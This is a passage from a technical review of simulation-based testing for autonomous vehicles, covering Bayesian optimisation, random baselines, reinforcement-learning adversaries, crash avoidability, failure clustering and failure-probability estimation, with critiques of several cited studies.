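where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no margin, the rule favours 41 m, right beside the old test, because even a tiny improvement counts. With a margin of 0.5 it prefers 50 m, where the model knows little. Staying near known high scores is called exploitation, and testing uncertain areas is exploration. Probability of improvement with a small margin exploits heavily, so it can get stuck at a local optimum.

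Thompson sampling draws a random curve from those that are plausible under the Gaussian process, then runs the test where that curve is highest. Near 40 m, all plausible curves are close to 1. At 60 m they vary widely and some peak there, so the search occasionally explores such uncertain areas without anyone having to tune a margin.

The Bayesian sampler of Ramakrishna and colleagues uses a third rule, the upper confidence bound, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean. They set the multiple to √30, or about 5.5, which strongly favours exploration. But they also limit how far rain, cloud and the sun may change, so each choice must come from a small region of the parameter space.

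### A motion planner with two kinds of failure

Awasthi and colleagues tested whether Bayesian optimisation could replace the two large grids they had run on the highway scene. The system under test was a motion planner that repeatedly computes the best steering and acceleration for the next stretch of road. Avoiding the vehicle ahead is an absolute constraint in the planner, so no collisions occurred in the tests. The planner failed in two other ways. Sometimes the car left the road while overtaking, and sometimes the planner's solver found no valid plan even at the start.

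In the smaller grid, the ego vehicle drove at 5 to 25 m/s, the vehicle ahead drove at 0 to 20 m/s, and the initial gap was 50 to 100 m. The ego vehicle left the road in 56 of the 1,331 runs, and the solver failed in 52. In the six-parameter grid, the ego vehicle left the road in 6,174 of the 19,800 runs, and the solver failed in 720. The planner's model does not include side wind or road grip, two of the three added parameters, so the planner kept commanding fast overtaking manoeuvres in strong wind and on ice.

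Each Bayesian search ended when it had found at least one failure of each type. This stopping rule relies on the finished grids, since a tester without them would not know there were two types to find. With three parameters, every search began with 15 seed tests and was limited to 150 runs in total. The researchers combined two acquisition functions with two scores and ran ten searches for each combination. One score was the car's largest sideways displacement, which rises gradually towards the 3.5 m that counts as leaving the road. The other was the solver's status, which only records whether it found a plan.

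| Acquisition function | Score | Searches that found both types |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | solver status | 10 of 10 |
| Thompson sampling | sideways displacement | 10 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | solver status | 8 of 10 |
| Probability of improvement | sideways displacement | 5 of 10 |

The five failed searches in the last row got stuck in local optima. After finding a road departure, they kept testing nearby. The displacement score also did not indicate solver failures. A run without a plan produces no movement, so it received an unremarkable score of 1.75 m, the car's starting position. The solver status stays the same until the first solver failure, so until then the model has nothing to learn from and the search can only explore.

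Thompson sampling on displacement was the only combination without unusually long searches. The paper plots the median search length for all four combinations and reports that each is below 100 runs, including seeds.

With six parameters and 30 seed tests, the researchers used only Thompson sampling. Searches guided by displacement alone found road departures quickly, but the number of runs they needed to find solver failures varied widely, and one needed 472. Alternating between the two scores reduced the mean, median and spread of the number of runs. Awasthi and colleagues conclude that their method needs 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than brute-force testing.

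### What random draws would have achieved

The claimed saving is real, but it comes from comparing a search that stops at the first failure of each type with a grid that always runs to the end. Random draws with the same stopping rule would be a fairer comparison, and the grid results can be used to estimate how they would do.

Let *a* be the share of tests that end off the road and *b* the share with a solver failure. Random draws take 1/*a* tests on average to find a road departure and 1/*b* to find a solver failure. Adding the two counts the wait for the first failure of any kind twice, and this wait is 1/(*a* + *b*) tests on average. The expected number of tests until both types have appeared is therefore

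1/*a* + 1/*b* − 1/(*a* + *b*).

For the smaller grid, this gives 23.8 + 25.6 − 12.3 = 37 tests, and for the larger one, 3.2 + 27.5 − 2.9 = 28 tests.

| | 3 parameters | 6 parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Road departures | 4.2% | 31.2% |
| Solver failures | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Random tests until both appear, mean | 37 | 28 |
| Random tests until both appear, median | 30 | 19 |
| Saving compared with the full grid | 36 times | 711 times |

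Random draws would thus also save one to two orders of magnitude over the grid, or slightly more. A median "below 100" does not show that Bayesian optimisation beat the random median of 30. The saving rose from one order of magnitude to two because the grid grew 15-fold, while solver failures stayed about as common and road departures became much more common.

The calculation assumes that random draws fail as often as grid tests. They may fail somewhat less often, because a grid that includes the ends of each range samples edges and corners more heavily than random draws do, and the failures in the smaller grid lie towards one corner (a fast ego vehicle, a slow vehicle ahead and a short gap). But even if both shares were half as large, the averages would be 74 and 56, still below 100.

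With six parameters, the surrogate model had little room to improve on random search. If the 30 seed tests behave like random draws, they contain both types of failure in 67 per cent of searches before the surrogate chooses any tests. In the remaining third, random draws would find the missing solver failure after another 27.5 tests on average. Even perfect guidance could therefore save only about nine tests per search on average.

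Poor guidance can slow a search much more than that. Within 150 runs, random draws would miss one of the failure types in only 0.4 per cent of searches, but 7 of the 20 searches that used probability of improvement missed one. One guided search took 472 runs to find a solver failure, and the chance that random draws would need that many is about one in 40 million. The displacement score must have kept that search away from the solver failures by drawing it to the much larger area where the car leaves the road.

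The comparisons between the study's own methods don't depend on the baseline. Probability of improvement missed failures in seven of 20 searches, while Thompson sampling missed none in 20, a difference that chance would rarely produce (*p* ≈ 0.008). Alternating between scores is also an easy fix for a search that overlooks one kind of failure.

### Comparisons with a random baseline

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their two adaptive methods with a grid, random draws and a Halton sequence, using 250 scenes for each method. The car had a camera-based neural network and a separate emergency brake that used radar. The scenes varied the road segment, weather, time of day, traffic and camera faults. A scene counted as high-risk if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of scores from an earlier set of scenes.

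| Sampler | High-risk scenes | Total time (min) | High-risk scenes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 56% | 309 | 27 |
| Random | 66% | 323 | 31 |
| Halton | 71% | 315 | 34 |
| Neighbourhood search | 83% | 332 | 38 |
| Bayesian optimisation | 92% | 897 | 15 |

Bayesian optimisation had the highest share of high-risk scenes but found only half as many of them per hour as random sampling. The computation for its Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of tests, so doubling the tests multiplies the computation by eight. In the first hour, the Bayesian sampler completed 19 scenes while the random sampler completed 47, and about 31 of those 47 would be high-risk. The Bayesian search also started from the random sampler's results, and its figures in the table don't include those runs.

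The result would change with a slower simulator. A random scene took about 1.3 minutes, and Bayesian optimisation added about 2.3 minutes to each. Since 92 per cent of its scenes qualified, against 66 per cent of random ones, Bayesian optimisation would find qualifying scenes faster if a single simulation took longer than about six minutes. But no method can raise the share by more than half when two thirds of random scenes already qualify.

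The score also affects which scenes a search finds. It includes an estimated collision risk, calculated partly from the rain, the road segment and the state of the sensors, so a scene with bad conditions can count as high-risk even if the car drives well. Violations were much less common than high-risk scenes because the controller and the emergency brake usually prevented them. Neighbourhood search found the most scenes with violations, ahead of Bayesian optimisation.

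Guided search looks better when failures are rare. *Where World Models Break* (2026) searched for inputs that cause large errors in world models, which are neural networks that predict how a scene will develop. Its results are not direct evidence about driving software, but the search problem is similar. With 64 tests from a library of 12,016 candidates, random search reached the error threshold in 10.9 per cent of attempts, while a Gaussian process with an upper confidence bound reached it in 40.6 per cent. The paper's own method reached it in 54.7 per cent, though its lead over the Gaussian process could be due to chance (*p* = 0.061).

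Random search succeeded 10.9 per cent of the time with 64 tests, which implies that only about 0.18 per cent of the candidates exceed the threshold. It would need about 290 tests to match the Gaussian process's 40.6 per cent success rate, so guidance reduced the number of tests by more than three quarters here. The motion planner's failures were about 20 times as common.

### Scenarios with hundreds of numbers

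Surrogates can support other searches too. An evolutionary search might generate a thousand new tests, predict their scores with a surrogate, and simulate only the ten most promising. This works only if the predictions are good enough, and good predictions are harder to make when a scenario has many parameters. A common rule of thumb limits Gaussian processes to about 20 parameters.

In *Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization for Simulation Based Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, a 2026 conference paper, Osikowicz, McMinn and colleagues went far beyond that limit, using 461 numbers to describe a road network and up to 40 other vehicles. They trained several models on 4,000 results and measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse. The Gaussian process scored −20.7, while a random forest, which averages the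 predictions of many decision trees, scored 0.83.

The Gaussian process's poor result may reflect its settings as much as the number of parameters. The researchers left all models at their default settings, and a default Gaussian process predicts a score of 0 wherever it has no nearby data, but most scenarios scored well above 0. The random forest's result may overstate how well it predicts new scenarios. The 4,000 results came from 1,000 scenarios, each run at four frame rates, and the frame rate changed most scores very little. The paper describes the division into training and test data only as randomised. If the researchers didn't keep the four runs of a scenario together, the random forest could often have predicted a test score from a nearly identical run in its training data.

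The random forest was still useful in an actual search. The program looked for the scenario with the worst driving score in a library of 100,000, with a computing budget equal to 100 full-quality runs. It could fit in more runs by simulating at 10 frames per second instead of 60, which takes a sixth of the computation, if the surrogate predicted that this would change the score little. At least 10 per cent of the runs had to use full quality. Osikowicz and colleagues measured progress by the gap between the worst score found so far and the worst in the library, added up over the search.

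Over 50 repetitions, the total was 36.7 per cent better than for random search. At the end of the budget, the guided search had the better result in 69 per cent of pairings with a random one. Part of the gain came from using lower-quality simulations, which take less computing time. The total was 16.8 per cent better than for Bayesian optimisation that used only full-quality simulations. That improvement came early in the search, as the final results did not differ measurably. If the 36.7 and 16.8 per cent figures are both reductions relative to the other method, guidance alone improved on random search by about 24 per cent, which is a solid gain in a difficult search space but far less than a tenfold one.

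### Reinforcement learning over simulator settings

The methods described so far choose all values before a run starts. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent can change them at every time step. The agent observes the situation, acts and receives a reward, and over many runs it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. This suits tests whose outcome depends on a sequence of events, such as another driver speeding up just as the ego vehicle begins to merge.

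Cho and Behl (2020), in *Towards Automated Safety Coverage and Testing for Autonomous Vehicles with Reinforcement Learning*, let an agent control the weather, the time of day and one other car while Baidu Apollo drove across a junction. The reward was 100 for a collision and otherwise 1 divided by the time to collision. The agent learned to set the fog to its maximum, so Apollo could no longer read the traffic light and stopped. The researchers consider this correct behaviour, though stopping suddenly in traffic can also be dangerous.

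The reward formula may have encouraged this. It divides the difference between the two cars' speeds by the distance between them, ignoring direction. Taken literally, it gives no reward when the cars drive towards each other at 10 m/s each, because the difference in speed is zero. If Apollo stands still and the other car approaches at 10 m/s from 20 m away, the reward is 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. So the agent could gain by stopping Apollo even if that made a crash less likely.

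In another experiment, the agent controlled only the speed of the other car, which could be negative. The agent waited until Apollo was behind that car and then reversed the car into Apollo. The paper reports no random baseline for either experiment, so it shows that an agent can find such situations but not that it finds them faster than random search.

*Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compared a reinforcement learning agent with cross-entropy sampling. Cross-entropy sampling draws tests from a probability distribution and repeatedly shifts it towards the values that scored best. Both methods controlled a car driving ahead of several others, which used adaptive cruise control and could change lanes. A test succeeded if the following cars crashed while the lead car stayed safe.

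| Scene | Method | Successes in 1,000 tests | Seconds per simulation | Successes per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane | Cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 528 |
| Single lane | Reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 51 |
| Multi-lane | Cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 193 |
| Multi-lane | Reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 77 |

The agent found more crashes per test on the multi-lane road, but its simulations took over three times as long, so cross-entropy sampling found more per hour in both scenes. This is perhaps partly because cross-entropy sampling only adjusted the parameters of a prepared manoeuvre, while the agent had to learn to steer and accelerate from 346 sensor readings. The agent can therefore discover manoeuvres that nobody prepared. Random draws, which Chang and colleagues did not test either, might have done well on the single-lane road, where more than half of the cross-entropy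 tests caused a crash.

Awasthi and colleagues object that an agent has to learn again whenever the driving software changes, so the method takes a lot of computation during development. Surrogates share this problem to some extent, since old simulation results may not hold for new software, but repeating 15 seed tests takes much less computation than repeating thousands of training runs.

### When guidance pays

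Learning from earlier tests can save more tests when failures are rarer. At the motion planner study's failure rate of 4 per cent, random sampling needs about 25 tests to find a given type of failure, not many more than a Bayesian search uses as seeds. At 0.18 per cent it needs about 550 tests, and at 0.01 per cent about 10,000.

Rare failures favour learning from earlier tests only if the score changes gradually as tests get closer to failure. With a pass-or-fail score, a region that fills 0.1 per cent of the space is as hard to find with a surrogate as with random draws, and the surrogate takes longer to choose each test. Testers can often replace such a score with a gradual one. For the solver failures, one option is to measure how far the planner has to relax its constraints before a plan exists, which could rise well before the planner fails outright. Each known type of failure needs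 a gradual score, or the search will favour the types that have one.

A slope is harder to learn when there are many parameters. If one test gives the model information on a fifth of each parameter's range, three parameters divide the space into 5³ = 125 regions and six divide it into 5⁶ = 15,625. Only parameters that affect the score add much to this number. Awasthi and colleagues used a Gaussian process that fits a separate length scale to each parameter. The starting position had little influence in their study, so it got a long length scale and hardly added to the number of regions.

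Whether learning from earlier tests finds failures faster can also depend on how many machines are available. With 100 machines, 1,000 random tests take as long as 10 tests run one after another. A search that picks one test at a time takes five times as long to run only 50. Choosing tests in batches shortens the search, but each choice then uses less information.

Testers rarely know in advance how rare failures are, but they can estimate this from a first batch of random tests, which can also seed a guided search. If 100 random tests find several failures of every type that matters, a guided search would save little time. If they find none but some scores come close to failure, a guided search is worth trying, preferably in comparison with more random tests given the same computing time. The two shouldn't be compared by number of failures, because guided searches tend to return to parameter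 values close to those where the car has already failed.

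## Which of the failures found are worth fixing?

Many of the collisions a search finds are near-duplicates. In others, no driver could have avoided the crash, or it happened only because another simulated car behaved absurdly. Engineers need to remove these before they start repairs. A failure's priority also depends on how often it would happen on real roads, which takes different methods to estimate.

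### When no driver could have stopped

A car travelling at speed *v*, with a reaction time of *r* seconds and braking at *a*, needs a stopping distance of

*v* × *r* + *v*² ÷ (2*a*).

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars, 12 m ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s, on a street with no room to swerve. With a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and hard braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 3 + 14.1 = 17.1 m to stop. It reaches her after 0.95 seconds, still travelling at 9 m/s. If she walks at 2 m/s, she needs one second to cross the car's 2 m wide path, so the car hits her. A human driver who takes a second to react would hit her before starting to brake.

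Judging by stopping distance alone can make an avoidable collision look unavoidable. At 2.2 m/s the pedestrian needs only 0.91 seconds to cross the car's path, so the braking car just misses her although it cannot stop in time. Whether a collision is unavoidable also depends on the moment at which the calculation starts. A driver who had slowed to 10 m/s beside the parked cars would have needed only 8.3 m to stop.

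*ReactBench-AD* (2026), a benchmark that inserts objects into a car's path, marks a collision as unavoidable if no constant braking of up to 8 m/s² would prevent it. With a look-ahead time of half a second, collisions were unavoidable in 22 per cent of the samples in one dataset and 28 per cent in another. At longer look-ahead times, none were unavoidable. Unavoidable samples distort a count of failures more than a comparison between models. Leaving them out changed the measured improvements by at most 0.2 percentage points, presumably because no model could avoid those collisions.

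*Teach-to-Crash* (Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim, 2026), which uses language models to write collision scenarios for CARLA, applies a looser test. A collision counts as avoidable if, at any moment in the last two seconds before impact, the car had 5 m of free space to one side or a clear distance ahead greater than *v*² ÷ 13 + 1.5 m. In one set-up, 40 per cent of the collisions were avoidable, and in another with a different speed policy for the ego vehicle, 80 per cent were. Ghazal and colleagues chose the thresholds themselves and call the result weak evidence. Taken literally, their rule also counts a collision as avoidable when another car cuts in one second before the crash, because the road was clear just before that, even though nobody had a reason to brake then.

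Avoidability is also different from fault. Distelzweig and colleagues score every contact with a pedestrian or cyclist as the ego vehicle's fault, which would include the collision at 12 m.

### Rerunning the last two seconds

A more direct way to find out whether a crash was avoidable is to rerun the simulation with the car driving differently. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues, 2020) does this for a simple planner at an intersection without traffic lights. After each collision, the program rewinds the simulation by two seconds and tries up to 100 other settings of the planner's three parameters. If all of them fail, it hands the car to a separate policy that has learned to avoid collisions. In every rerun, the other vehicles react to the car instead of repeating their earlier movements.

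In one scene, an oncoming vehicle turns across the ego vehicle's path, and in the other a vehicle crosses from the side. The researchers trained two sets of 50 driving policies for the other vehicles, one with similar behaviour and one with varied behaviour. Combining each policy with 300 starting positions gave 15,000 tests per row:

| Scene | Other drivers | Failures | Other settings avoid it | Only the other policy avoids it | Neither avoids it |
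|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning | similar | 100 | 52 | 20 | 28 |
| Turning | varied | 153 | 75 | 63 | 15 |
| Crossing | similar | 23 | 12 | 0 | 11 |
| Crossing | varied | 235 | 102 | 53 | 80 |

Of the 511 failures, 134 (26 per cent) fall into the last column, so engineers could give them a lower priority. The ego vehicle had a top speed of 2 m/s and could brake at 1 m/s², so it needed two seconds to stop from full speed. It could therefore have avoided anything that stood still. Some of the remaining collisions happened because another car left its course and drove straight at the ego vehicle.

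The last column may still include avoidable collisions, since it only shows that these particular attempts failed. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby, 2026) describes a CARLA scene in which a vending machine juts into the lane but always leaves enough room to pass. The rule-based expert driver hit it in every run, so a test that used this expert as its reference driver would have classified the road as blocked.

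Some failures can be avoided with different planner settings, but settings chosen with hindsight may cause other crashes. In one case, the car ahead stopped suddenly at a corner. The ego vehicle braked, then accelerated again and hit it, because the planner only considered vehicles within a certain angle and the stopped car was outside it. A wider angle would have prevented this collision, but Nishiyama and colleagues warn that it could affect the planner's behaviour in other situations.

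Testers can also account for avoidability before the first run. In *Generating Safety-Critical Test Scenarios for Motion Planning Algorithms of Autonomous Vehicles*, Klischat (2023) computes all the positions the ego vehicle could still reach without a collision, then moves the other vehicles to shrink this set while still leaving a way out. Since the set doesn't depend on the planner, the same scenarios can test any planner. *ScenePilot* (2026) similarly looks for crashes that are physically avoidable but that the current driving software can't avoid.

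### Why adaptive stress testing repeated itself

Adaptive stress testing searches for a system's most likely failures by using reinforcement learning or a tree search to control the system's surroundings. In the driving version, it controls the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) explains why the method tended to return the same useless failure.

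The original reward subtracts points at each step according to how unusual the pedestrian's behaviour and the sensor errors are. It subtracts another 10,000 points if the run ends without a failure, plus 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. The highest total therefore comes from the failure that needs the least unusual behaviour, regardless of whether the car drove badly or the search has already found the same failure 20 times.

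The test scene had two cars approaching a crosswalk, with a pedestrian on each side. Coming within half a metre counted as a failure. The original method returned 25 failures, and in all of them a pedestrian walked up to a car that had already stopped.

Corso and colleagues tried two changes. The first uses the rules of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which define when a gap becomes dangerous and how each road user must then respond. A collision counts only if the car broke these rules for more than a chosen share of the run. When the search used the original reward in a simpler scene with one car and one pedestrian, the car had usually behaved properly before the collisions. With the new reward, it broke the rules in every recorded collision, and in most of them for over a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors kept it from braking at all for a pedestrian directly ahead. The published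 formula probably contains a sign error, because it deducts more points from unsuccessful runs the worse the car behaved, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

The second change gives points for failures that differ from those already found. The program cuts each path into the same number of segments, takes the centre of each segment, and averages the distances between matching centres. In the scene with two cars, this changed the results as follows:

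| Failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| Second car gets too close to the first | 0 | 6 |

The search now found three kinds of failure instead of one, in the same number of iterations. But the pedestrian still caused 15 of the 25 failures, since a pedestrian can approach a stopped car along many paths. Neither a reward for variety nor a reward for fault removes both duplicates and irrelevant failures, and the researchers left combining the rewards for future work.

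### When are two failures the same?

A diversity score depends on what it compares. Ghazal and colleagues compare the instructions given to the other vehicles. Each instruction specifies a vehicle, a time step, one of eight positions around the ego vehicle, and a speed band. If two scenarios have four instructions each and share three, they contain five different instructions, so their distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. The average distance over all pairs was 0.547, so the scenarios differ, but they could still all end in the same rear-end collision.

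Other researchers classify the collisions themselves. In *From Conflicts to Collisions*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report up to 12 distinct types in one run on Baidu Apollo, twice as many as earlier methods found. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes 8 × 11 × 11 = 968 possible types. These counts can be compared only between studies that use the same categories, because finer categories split the same crashes into more types.

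Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether it is better to compare parameters or outcomes in *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles*. They described the most dangerous moment of a run by two angles. The first is the difference between the vehicles' headings, which separates a head-on collision from a rear-end one. The second is the direction from the ego vehicle to the other vehicle, which shows whether the ego vehicle's front, side or rear is at risk. With the study's settings, two crashes with the same heading difference count as the same if their second angles are within about 24 degrees of each other.

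The search was an evolutionary one with 500 scenarios per generation and 60 generations. It divides each generation into groups of similar scenarios, called species, and carries the most dangerous member of each into the next generation. One version formed the groups by the two angles and the other by the parameters, which were the vehicles' entry times and the other vehicle's speed. These are the results of one representative run out of ten:

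| Scene | Grouping | Scenarios returned | Distinct by angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | angles | 4 | 4 |
| Intersection | parameters | 6 | 2 |
| Roundabout | angles | 3 | 3 |
| Roundabout | parameters | 9 | 2 |

Grouping by angles was bound to do well on a measure based on the same angles, but the parameter version does have a real defect. Both vehicles follow fixed paths at constant speeds, so only the difference between their entry times matters. If both enter four seconds later, the crash is the same, yet the search counts it as new. The ego vehicle always drives at 5 m/s and never reacts, so the study shows how to sort collisions but doesn't test any driving software.

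### Dynasto: valid failures and their patterns

Some collisions are caused more by the simulated traffic than by the ego vehicle. In *AETHER*, for example, the replayed cars repeatedly hit the ego vehicle from behind, and the ego vehicle was stationary in about a tenth of those collisions. Adversarial searches produce similar artefacts because a simulated car can easily cause a crash by cutting in impossibly close.

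Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, built a search that rewards only valid failures. It runs on a simulated two-lane highway with the ego vehicle and one adversary. The central rule is a safe distance, calculated with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds, braking of 5 m/s² for both cars, and a 5 m margin. If the ego vehicle drives at 25 m/s and the adversary moves in front of it at 20 m/s, the safe distance is

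(25² − 20²) ÷ (2 × 5) + 25 × 0.2 + 5 = 32.5 m.

The program discards a collision as invalid if the adversary cuts in closer than this distance, brakes when the gap is already too short, or accelerates behind the ego vehicle in the same lane. All three rules are written in signal temporal logic, so the program can check every crash automatically.

The rules can also discard real faults. When both vehicles are travelling at 25 m/s, the safe distance is 10 m. If the ego vehicle closes to 8 m behind the adversary and the adversary then brakes, the rules classify the collision as invalid, even though the ego vehicle caused the short gap.

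The search has two steps. In the first, the adversary learns by reinforcement learning when to change lanes, speed up or slow down. It earns 30 points for a valid collision and loses points for an invalid one, with the penalty depending on how far it fell short of the safe distance. In the second, an evolutionary search varies the starting positions, lanes, headings and speeds of both cars, and chooses which of the adversary's recorded manoeuvres to replay. The ego vehicle still reacts live, and the same rules apply. The first step used 3,000 of the 4,000 tests, and the second used the other 1,000.

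Humeniuk and colleagues tested two ego controllers, each at least ten times. They summarise the gain as 60 to 70 per cent more valid failures than with the trained adversary alone, but elsewhere give about 78 per cent for the second controller. Optimising the starting conditions and the adversary at the same time worked less well than optimising them in two steps, which found 11 per cent more failures on the first controller.

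To remove duplicates, the program compares the cars' relative positions and speeds in the last eight time steps. This left about 200 unique failures per controller. The program then writes each failure as a sequence of events, with one code per time step. For example, 0-0-0-6-0-0-7-7-999 means that the adversary cut in (6), later braked (7), and the cars collided (999). The distance between two sequences is the number of codes that have to be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one into the other. The program links each failure to its most similar ones and looks for densely connected groups, or clusters.

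Grouping the 200 failures by shared pattern reduced them to about 12 failure modes. In some, the ego vehicle changed lanes into the car beside it. In others, it failed to brake for a slowing car, or cut in so closely that the car behind hit it. An engineer can watch one video per mode instead of all 200, although a shared pattern doesn't prove a shared cause. The distance measure also counts uneventful time steps, so adding three zeros at the start gives a distance of 3, while removing the adversary's braking altogether gives only 2.

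For the second controller, the evolutionary search over starting conditions found 31 per cent more failures than a random one. Across both controllers, it found only about 10 per cent more clusters, a difference that could be due to chance. Many of the extra failures may therefore have been further examples of known patterns. Both controllers were small networks in a two-dimensional simulator, so we can infer little about real driving software from the 12 patterns themselves.

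### Finding the boundary of a failure

Once engineers have picked a failure, they can vary one parameter at a time to see where it stops. The car that never brakes makes a simple example, because it hits the pedestrian whenever her walking speed times the trigger distance lies between 75 and 105. Suppose a search has found the collision at 2.8 m/s and 36 m, and a run at 56 m is safe. The tester keeps the speed fixed and repeatedly tries the midpoint between the last collision and the nearest safe run:

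| Trigger distance (m) | Result | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | safe | 36 and 46 m |
| 41 | safe | 36 and 41 m |
| 38.5 | safe | 36 and 38.5 m |
| 37.25 | collision | 37.25 and 38.5 m |
| 37.875 | safe | 37.25 and 37.875 m |

Five runs have narrowed a 20 m interval to about 60 cm around the true boundary of 37.5 m. Doing the same for walking speed at 36 m gives collisions from 2.08 to 2.92 m/s. Changing the fog density makes no difference, which suggests that the camera is not the problem. If a vehicle running real software stopped colliding when the fog density fell from 0.7 to 0.6, we would suspect perception first.

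Halving works only if repeated runs give the same result, and in CARLA they often don't, even with a fixed random seed. Bulat and colleagues therefore repeat each test, fit a curve to the results, and look for the value at which it crosses 50 per cent. In one series, they narrowed the gap between two parked cars from 3.64 m to zero in 12 steps, with three runs at each width. They measured separately how often the car tried to drive through and how often it got through without contact. At the four widths too narrow for the car, a driving model called TFv6 stopped in all 12 runs, while another, BridgeDrive, hit the parked cars in all 12. Engineers can locate a boundary for TFv6. BridgeDrive tried to drive through at every width, so its problem is the decision to go rather than inaccurate steering.

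Varying one parameter at a time can mislead when parameters interact. The pedestrian's two ranges, 30 to 37.5 m and 2.08 to 2.92 m/s, form a rectangle with two safe corners. Distance times speed is too low for a collision at one (30 × 2.08 = 62.4) and too high at the other (37.5 × 2.92 = 109.5). A collision also occurs at 50 m and 2 m/s, far outside the rectangle. To find the curved strip of collisions, the tester has to repeat the search at several walking speeds or vary a quantity that combines both parameters.

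Bulat and colleagues test left turns across oncoming traffic, changing the time gap between oncoming cars in two ways. One series of tests varies the cars' speed, and the other varies their spacing. If the software's behaviour changes at the same time gap in both series, the gap itself is probably what matters. Otherwise, speed or spacing has an effect of its own.

Another kind of interaction can hide the cause completely. Suppose dense fog and dark clothing are each enough to make the camera miss a pedestrian, and a failing scene has both. Clearing only the fog or changing only the clothing doesn't prevent the collision, so both look harmless. Their effect shows up only in a test that changes both at once.

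### Varying the scene but keeping the cause

*Bug2Scenario* (Cao, Mao and colleagues, 2026) varies several features of a scene at once and checks whether the failure still has the same cause. It starts with 30 failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, that an earlier tool had found in CARLA. A language model first describes the cause, such as a vehicle blocking the planned route, and the conditions that have to stay the same. The model then proposes changes to the traffic, route or weather. Fixed rules turn each proposal into a runnable scene and reject impossible ones, such as those that place a vehicle off the road. After the run, reviewers use videos and logs to decide whether the cause is unchanged.

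For comparison, the same six language models also received only a summary of the scene and the type of failure, such as "collision". Each method produced 180 variants:

| | With the cause | With the failure type only |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 94 | 87 |
| Same cause confirmed | 65 | 53 |
| Same cause confirmed or partly preserved | 99 | 80 |
| Same cause confirmed, 72 variants of scenes with collisions | 8 | 11 |

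The difference between 65 and 53 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.104). The difference between 99 and 80 is statistically clearer (*p* = 0.011), but the test treats all 180 pairs as independent when they come from only 30 original failures. For scenes with collisions, describing the cause gave no advantage in confirmed cases.

Only 65 of the 94 failing variants had a confirmed match with the original cause, so a variant that fails does not necessarily test the same fault. In one case, the method without the cause turned a collision with a vehicle on the route into a red-light violation. An engineer who used that variant to check a fix for the collision would have been testing a different failure.

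Variants that no longer fail are also useful, because they show which changes remove the problem. The third row has at least five of these among its 99 variants, since only 94 failed at all. Cao and colleagues suggest rerunning the whole family after a software update. A repair that works only for the original weather and positions would then fail on some of the variants.

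## What does a search say about how often the car would fail?

The share of tests that fail in a search doesn't measure how often the car would fail on the road, because the search chooses which parameter values to test. In the pedestrian study by Majumdar and colleagues, the same software crashed in 7 of 100 random tests, but in 20 of 100 when the search started with Halton points and then looked locally for fast collisions.

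Random tests don't give a real-world failure rate either if they treat all values in the declared ranges as equally common. The car that never brakes hits the pedestrian in 5 per cent of the parameter space. If real pedestrians walked only at 2 to 3 m/s, with all speeds in that range equally common, the car would hit 36 per cent of them. To convert a share of the parameter space into a real-world failure rate, testers need the natural distribution, which describes how often parameter values and their combinations occur on real roads.

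Most of the methods described so far are forms of falsification, the search for any run that violates a requirement. One such run shows that the software has a problem, but the probability of failure depends on every region where the car fails and on how often traffic enters each one. Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha (2019), in *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, object that falsification often returns exotic scenarios that don't help engineers decide what to fix first.

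### The likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing, the method that kept sending a pedestrian into a stopped car, lies between falsification and estimation because its penalties for unusual behaviour come from a probability model. The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the run's log-probability is the sum of the steps' log-probabilities. The search can therefore reward each step with its log-probability, and the failure with the highest total is the most likely one.

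If a sensor error follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, an error of size *a* carries a penalty of ½(*a*/σ)² points. A single error of 3σ has a penalty of 4.5 points, while three errors of 1σ in successive steps have a total penalty of only 1.5. The difference of 3 points makes the second sequence e³, or about 20, times as likely. If both cause a crash, the search ranks the three small errors above the single large one.

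The most likely failure can be a small part of the total risk. Suppose each parameter value that causes one kind of crash is ten times as likely as each value that causes a second kind, but the second kind occurs across a region 100 times as large. The second kind then happens ten times as often, but the search returns the first. Norden and colleagues also object that these methods need an explicit step-by-step model of the system, and that model may behave differently from the real software.

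### Correcting for the choice of tests

The direct way to estimate a failure probability *P* is to draw tests from the natural distribution and count the failures. *N* tests produce *NP* failures on average, and when failures are rare, the count typically varies by about √(*NP*). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(*NP*), so an error of 10 per cent requires about 100 failures. If the car fails once in 10,000 tests, observing 100 failures takes about a million tests.

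Importance sampling lets testers concentrate on dangerous values and corrects for this afterwards. Let *I*(*x*) be 1 if a test with the values *x* fails and 0 if it passes. Let *p*(*x*) be the density of the natural distribution at *x*, which measures how common such values are on real roads, and *q*(*x*) the density with which the testers draw them. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) turns an average over real traffic into an average over the tests:

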